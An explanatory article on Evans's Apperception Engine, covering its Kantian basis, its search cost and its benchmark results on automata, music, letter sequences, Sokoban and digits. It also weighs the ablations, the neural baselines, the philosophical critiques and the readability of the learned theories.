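The search soon becomes very large. To apply a rule, the solver considers every way of replacing its variables with objects. With three objects, there are 3² = 9 ways to replace two variables and 3⁴ = 81 ways to replace four, and each new variable triples the number. The solver must also consider each of these at every time step and for every atom that could appear in a rule. Evans and colleagues give a rough formula for the size of the parts of the program that take the most computation. For the ring theory's three sensors, two rules and ten steps, it gives about 7,200 atoms. Allowing four variables where two would do raises this to about 194,000. Types reduce the search by letting the solver skip combinations that make no sense, such as a cell being on. The engine also skips theories that differ only in the names of variables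 or the order of rules.

### What Evans takes from Kant

The name "apperception" and the idea of unity conditions come from philosophy. In *The Apperception Engine* (2022), a chapter in the collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, Evans reads part of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as a design for a mind. On this reading, Kant asks what any agent, human or not, must do to experience a single world of lasting objects that change according to laws.

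Kant starts from the idea that the senses don't deliver such a world ready-made. Evans gives the example of a robot whose camera records a yellow pixel to the left of a red one. The image doesn't show which object is in front, so the robot has to work it out. The same problem arises with time, because someone who looks over a large house from close up sees its parts one after another, even though they all exist at once.

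According to Evans, Kant thought the mind connects what it senses using rules. To see a clean jumper become dirty, and not the reverse, the mind needs a causal rule, such as "wallowing in mud makes clothes dirty". To see that the jumper can't be clean and dirty at the same time, it needs a judgement such as "every piece of clothing is either clean or dirty". These correspond respectively to the engine's causal rules and constraints. The engine's spatial unity condition comes from Kant's idea that all objects belong to one space, but it only requires that the objects be connected.

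Evans also stresses that, for Kant, the mind writes its own rules. It may adopt any rules, provided that the result is unified. Evans compares the mind to a machine that writes a program and then runs it.

Kant scholars disagree about what perceiving one event after another commits us to. Béatrice Longuenesse thinks it commits us only to looking for a causal rule. Evans openly takes the stronger reading, which he attributes to Michael Friedman among others, that we must already have one. He declines to argue the point from Kant's text and instead gives the practical reason that an agent can't predict anything from merely believing that some rule exists. That is a good reason to build the engine this way, but weak evidence about what Kant meant.

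Evans lists several ways in which the engine falls short of Kant. It receives the whole sequence at once, whereas Kant's agent makes sense of its experience as it goes along. It builds space out of parts, while Kant starts with a single space and divides it. Its language has no negation, no "there is" and no way to express possibility or necessity. Kant also held that two objects can appear simultaneous only if each affects the other, at least indirectly. Evans left this requirement out because it would make it very hard to find any theory.

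### Are the conditions Kant's, and do they amount to understanding?

In the chapter, Evans reduces Kant's basic ways of connecting experience to six relations: containment, comparison, the belonging of a feature to an object, succession, simultaneity and incompatibility. He argues that these are the smallest set needed to construct space and time. Compston (2024), in a review of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts whether the six relations can replace Kant's own list of forms, categories and principles. He points to containment, which Evans admits differs from Kant's idea of space. Compston still finds the chapter the most striking in the book and the approach promising.

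*Artificial Understanding* (Soeteman, 2022), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis with Evans on the examining committee, extends the engine in two ways to bring it closer to Kant. One version uses a richer logic to express more of Kant's forms of judgement. The other constructs space and time as part of making sense of its input. These extensions suggest that at least some of the differences from Kant come from the current program rather than the basic idea.

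Self-consciousness is a harder problem. In *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness*, another chapter in the same collection, Baiasu (2022) argues that combining observations by rules is necessary but not sufficient for cognition in Kant's sense. Kant says that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany everything I represent. An agent must therefore be able to recognise its representations as its own, and a set of rules doesn't provide this ability. Baiasu imagines a thermostat that has a rule for cooling a liquid before it boils. A second sensor measures air pressure and adjusts the boiling point in that rule. The device has one rule that governs another, but we wouldn't say that it understands anything about the liquid.

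The comparison with a thermostat leaves out an important difference. The Apperception Engine finds its own rules instead of following ones an engineer wrote, and it can posit objects that no sensor reports. But it has no self-consciousness of any kind, as Evans agrees. He hopes to let a future version observe some of its own activity and form a theory about it. Baiasu criticizes the stronger claim that such a machine is a cognitive agent, and notes that Evans doesn't make that claim in the 2022 chapter.

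Soeteman takes a different view, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that understanding consists of abilities and comes in degrees. One important ability is to model one's surroundings and try out possible actions in the model before taking them. The engine does the modelling part, since it can run a theory to predict what will happen, but it doesn't choose actions. By this standard it has some understanding, whether or not it is conscious.

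The memorising theory meets all four conditions but doesn't capture the fact that a sensor is simply alternating, so the conditions alone can't amount to understanding on either view. The engine avoids such theories by searching for the simplest one. Evans says that this goes beyond Kant, who gives no guidance on how to choose between unified interpretations.

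## How well does the Apperception Engine work, and where does it stop?

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on 356 short sequences from five domains. They chose tasks that are easy for people but were hard for machine learning systems at the time:

| Domain | What the engine had to work out | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | the next state of 11 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 249 of 256 |
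| Rhythms and tunes | how loud each drum or note is at the next step | 22 of 30 |
| Letter sequences | the next letter | 23 of 30 |
| Sight and touch | the next readings of light and touch sensors attached to the same cells | 17 of 20 |
| Hidden objects | where moving objects are while others block the view | 18 of 20 |

A task counts as solved only if every hidden value is right. For a tune, the engine must get the loudness of all eight notes right on a scale from 0 to 3, which a random guess would do about once in 65,000 attempts. A random guess would succeed once in 2,048 attempts for an automaton and once in six for a letter. The sequences in every domain contain fewer than 300 bits on average, and the engine had up to four hours on each sequence, running on an ordinary desktop computer.

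### What the engine found

The 11 cells of each automaton form a ring. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, and each combination can lead to on or off, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible automata. The engine attempted all of them. This is Rule 110, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
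|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The engine needed only two causal rules for this:

- If a cell is off and its right-hand neighbour is on, the cell turns on.
- If a cell and both its neighbours are on, the cell turns off.

These rules cover the three columns in which the cell changes (111, 101 and 001). In the other five, the frame axiom leaves the cell unchanged. The engine's input didn't include which cells were next to each other, so it had to construct the ring as well. Its theory includes 11 starting facts about which cell is next to which.

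Some of the letter sequences are puzzles by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the others come from the C-test, an intelligence test that Hernández-Orallo designed. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, a companion paper on the experiments, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) explain that a sequence such as a, b, b, c, c would make a poor test because it could continue with c (one a, two b's, three c's) or with d (the pairs ab, bc, cd). The C-test excludes sequences with two almost equally simple continuations, and the researchers checked that none of the Hofstadter puzzles has this ambiguity.

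One of the hardest puzzles is b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e. The letters come in groups of three, with b on either side of a middle letter that moves through the alphabet, but the five b's in a row make this pattern hard to see. The engine posited three latent cells that the sensor visits in turn. Two of them always hold b, while the third starts at a and advances one letter after each visit.

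The engine is about as good at filling gaps and inferring earlier states as it is at predicting later ones. The main exception is cellular automata, where it is worse at inferring earlier states because more than half of the automata erase all information about the starting state in a single step. Rule 0, for example, turns every cell off.

The engine failed on eight rhythms and tunes and four letter sequences because it ran out of time or memory before finding a theory. On seven automata and three other letter sequences, it found a theory that explained every reading and met the unity conditions, but the prediction was wrong. A short sequence can fit several theories, and the simplest isn't always the one that produced it.

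Evans and colleagues call the engine general-purpose because the same code runs in every domain, but they wrote a separate series of templates for each one. The automaton templates already contain a relation between pairs of cells, and the engine only has to find which cells that relation links. The sight and touch templates list the 11 cells that connect the sensors, so the engine doesn't have to invent them. The researchers also supplied alphabetical order for the letter sequences, and the order of the notes and loudness levels for the tunes. The engine can search without such templates, but it takes longer, and all the scores above come from runs that used them.

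### How fair are the comparisons?

Evans and colleagues compared the engine with two neural networks and two very simple strategies. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| | Automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Predict no change from the last step | 29.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Always predict the same value | 8.6 | 2.5 | 26.7 |
| Small feedforward network | 15.5 | 1.3 | 17.9 |
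| LSTM | 3.3 | 0.0 | 18.7 |

On automata and letters, both networks did worse than simply predicting no change. They started from random weights and were trained only on the one short sequence they had to continue, far too little data for a neural network. Evans and colleagues argue that this is the only fair comparison, because the engine is also given just one sequence. Also for fairness, they did not use a convolutional network, which would have had built-in information about which cells are neighbours.

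This seems reasonable as a test of learning from a single sequence. But the networks had no equivalent of the hand-written templates, and their input did not encode alphabetical order. The experiment also did not test how well a network would do after training on many other sequences. The published baseline scores cover only three of the five domains, although Evans and colleagues stress that neural networks typically struggle with tasks like the other two.

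The claim that the engine reached "human-level performance" on the letter sequences has weaker support. For human performance, Evans and colleagues cite Meredith's study of 25 students who worked on the "Blackburn dozen", a set of Hofstadter's problems. That set can cover at most 12 of the 30 sequences, and they give no human score for all 30. Solving 23 of 30 without practice is a good result, but establishing human-level performance would require scores from people on the same sequences.

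They also tried ILASP, a leading rule learner that, like the engine, uses answer set programming. It solved the two-sensor example from the original paper but ran out of memory on the automata, music and letter tasks. For one 11-cell automaton, ILASP produced a program of about 6,460 megabytes for the solver, compared with 83 megabytes for the engine. ILASP writes out every possible rule separately, whereas the engine gives the solver a few empty rules to fill in. Evans and colleagues point out that ILASP is a more general system and was not designed for this kind of task.

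### Which parts of the engine matter?

To find out what the unity conditions contribute, the researchers removed parts of the engine and ran it again. In the introductions to both papers, they write that they switched off each of the four conditions. The results in both cover only two of them, along with the preference for low cost:

| | Automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
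| Without conceptual unity | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Without the preference for low cost | 96.7 | 56.6 | 73.3 |

Temporal unity holds automatically, so there is nothing to switch off, but neither paper reports a test without static unity.

Accuracy collapses without conceptual unity, largely because the frame axiom relies on constraints to end old facts. Without constraints, a sensor that has been on and off at different times stays both forever. This result is strong evidence that the engine's language needs constraints, but weaker evidence for the broader idea, taken from Kant, that concepts must form a connected whole.

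Removing spatial unity made little difference. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on automata and by 3.4 on letters, where the drop amounts to one sequence out of 30. It did not change on music, where the supplied order of the notes already connects the sensors. The condition probably matters more in the sight and touch tasks, where no direct relation links a light sensor to a touch sensor. The engine has to connect them through the cells, which is how it infers that both respond to the same thing. But the researchers did not report testing those tasks without spatial unity, and they accept that some domains may not need it.

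It is more surprising that the preference for shorter theories mattered so little outside music, since it rules out theories that just memorise the readings. The templates may explain this, because they start small and limit the number of rules. A long memorising theory often won't fit, so the first theory the engine finds is already fairly simple.

### Coping with wrong readings

The original engine tries to explain every reading, including mistaken ones. Evans and colleagues gave it a sequence of 20 readings that were all "p" except for a "q" at step 3. The engine invented three new predicates just to count the steps until the "q".

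They therefore built a version that can leave readings unexplained. It adds a theory's complexity to a penalty for each reading the theory gets wrong, and chooses the theory with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is one point and a sensor alternates between on and off. The correct theory scores 5 for complexity and has no penalties. A theory in which the sensor is always on scores 1, plus a point for every "off". Over six readings its total is 4, so the engine would choose the wrong theory. Over twenty readings its total is 11, so the engine would choose the correct one.

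This version needs more data for the same reason. On ten simple repeating sequences, the original reached 100% accuracy with 10 steps, while the noise-tolerant version needed about 30. *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (2020), Evans's doctoral thesis, gives 45 steps in the text but just over 30 in the chart's caption. But the noise-tolerant version is much more accurate when the data contains errors. With 30% of the readings mislabelled in sequences of 100 steps, it was still 88% accurate, whereas the original did no better than chance once there were any errors.

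### Learning from images

The original engine also needs someone to sort its input into categories such as "on" and "off" beforehand. *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021), which Kohli co-authored, removes this requirement by adding a neural network. The network is part of the logic program, whereas most systems that combine networks and logic build the logic into the network.

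This is possible because the network is binary, with every weight and signal either 0 or 1. A unit switches on if at least half of its inputs match their weights. Logical rules can describe such a network completely, so the solver can choose the network's weights and the theory at the same time. The theory can then influence how the network classifies its inputs, and those classifications can influence the theory.

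A small example shows how the scoring works. Take the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, and replace each a with 00 or 01 and each b with 10 or 11. The network has to group these four inputs into classes, and the theory has to explain how the classes follow one another. The cheapest theory would put all four inputs in one class, so that nothing ever changes. To prevent this, the score includes a penalty at each step that grows with the number of different inputs in the class:

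| | Cost of theory | Penalty over six steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes that alternate | 5 | 6 × log₂ 2 = 6 | 11 |
| One class that never changes | 1 | 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 | 13 |

The lower total wins, so the engine recovers the alternation.

Evans and colleagues tested the Apperception Engine on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine received noisy black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels and the player's moves. The researchers gave it the size of the grid squares and the number of object types, but not what the objects looked like or how they moved. They wanted perfectly correct rules because small errors add up when a system plans ahead. A model that predicts each step with 99% accuracy has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

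The researchers used ten recorded games and allowed 48 hours for each. In three of the ten, the engine's theory predicted all the remaining steps correctly. Most of the games did not contain enough information to work out the rules. The researchers read the three successful theories and found that one was correct for Sokoban maps of any size with any number of blocks. That theory has 12 rules: four move the man, four detect that he is pushing a block, and four move the block. It leaves out the rules for when a move is allowed, such as the rule that a block can't move if another block is behind it.

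In the handwritten-digit experiment, a network already trained to recognise digits passed the engine, for each image, every digit to which it gave a probability above 10%. If an image might be a 1 or a 6, the engine chose whichever made the whole sequence simplest. In one case it correctly chose 1, although the network had given 6 a higher probability. The engine performed well with a few ambiguous images, but its accuracy dropped when sequences averaging 12 images contained ten ambiguous ones.

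This experiment also gives a better comparison with neural networks, because the researchers trained an LSTM on up to 10,000 sequences and gave it the same digit recogniser as the engine. More training helped the LSTM cope with ambiguous images. It still struggled with sequences with rising numbers, where the engine had the advantage of knowing the order of the numbers from the start.

### How far can the engine scale?

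The search remains the main obstacle. A single Sokoban game with 17 small images took 48 hours and five gigabytes of memory. Evans and colleagues hoped to move on to Atari games, but a game such as Pac-Man has more pixels, colours and objects, and more complicated rules. They suggested using a neural network to guide the search, or letting the engine build up knowledge from one task to the next. As a first step towards the second idea, they confirmed that the engine can learn alphabetical order on a simple task and reuse it later.

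The language of the theories is another limit. A rule always has the same effect, so the engine can't express that something usually happens or that it has two possible outcomes. Evans and colleagues propose to handle chance by letting a theory add new facts at any step, not just at the beginning. Theories also divide the world into separate categories and steps, so they can only roughly describe something like the flow of a liquid.

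### What does readability buy?

The Sokoban results show the benefit of readable theories most clearly. Three theories had perfect scores on the test data, and the researchers could tell which one was correct in general only by reading them. A person who reads a rule can consider cases that the test didn't cover.

A readable theory can still be wrong. The theories for the seven failed automata were just as readable as the others. Someone who already knows how the automaton works could spot the mistake, but someone relying on the engine to learn this might not.

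Reading a theory also takes skill and patience. The theory for the nursery rhyme "Three Blind Mice" has 44 clauses (10 rules and 34 starting facts). The engine gives its invented predicates names like "p3", which a reader has to interpret. In the Sokoban theory, one rule makes p3 true of a block when the man is directly above it and moves south. Another rule moves any block with p3 one square south. A reader has to combine the two rules to work out that p3 means "is being pushed south". Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theories are readable only for people comfortable with logic programs. They cite a study by Muggleton and colleagues in which people did better at a task after reading machine-learned rules, and they hoped to run a similar test with the engine's theories of number sequences.

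The alternative is to train a network first and try to explain it afterwards. One of the neural networks that Evans and colleagues compared with the engine on Sokoban was a compromise. It had to describe the board it predicted in nearly symbolic form before turning that description into an image. The descriptions roughly matched the board, although the images showed the blocks better than the man. But how the network got from one state to the next stayed hidden in its weights, whereas the Apperception Engine makes its predictions by running the same theory that a person reads.
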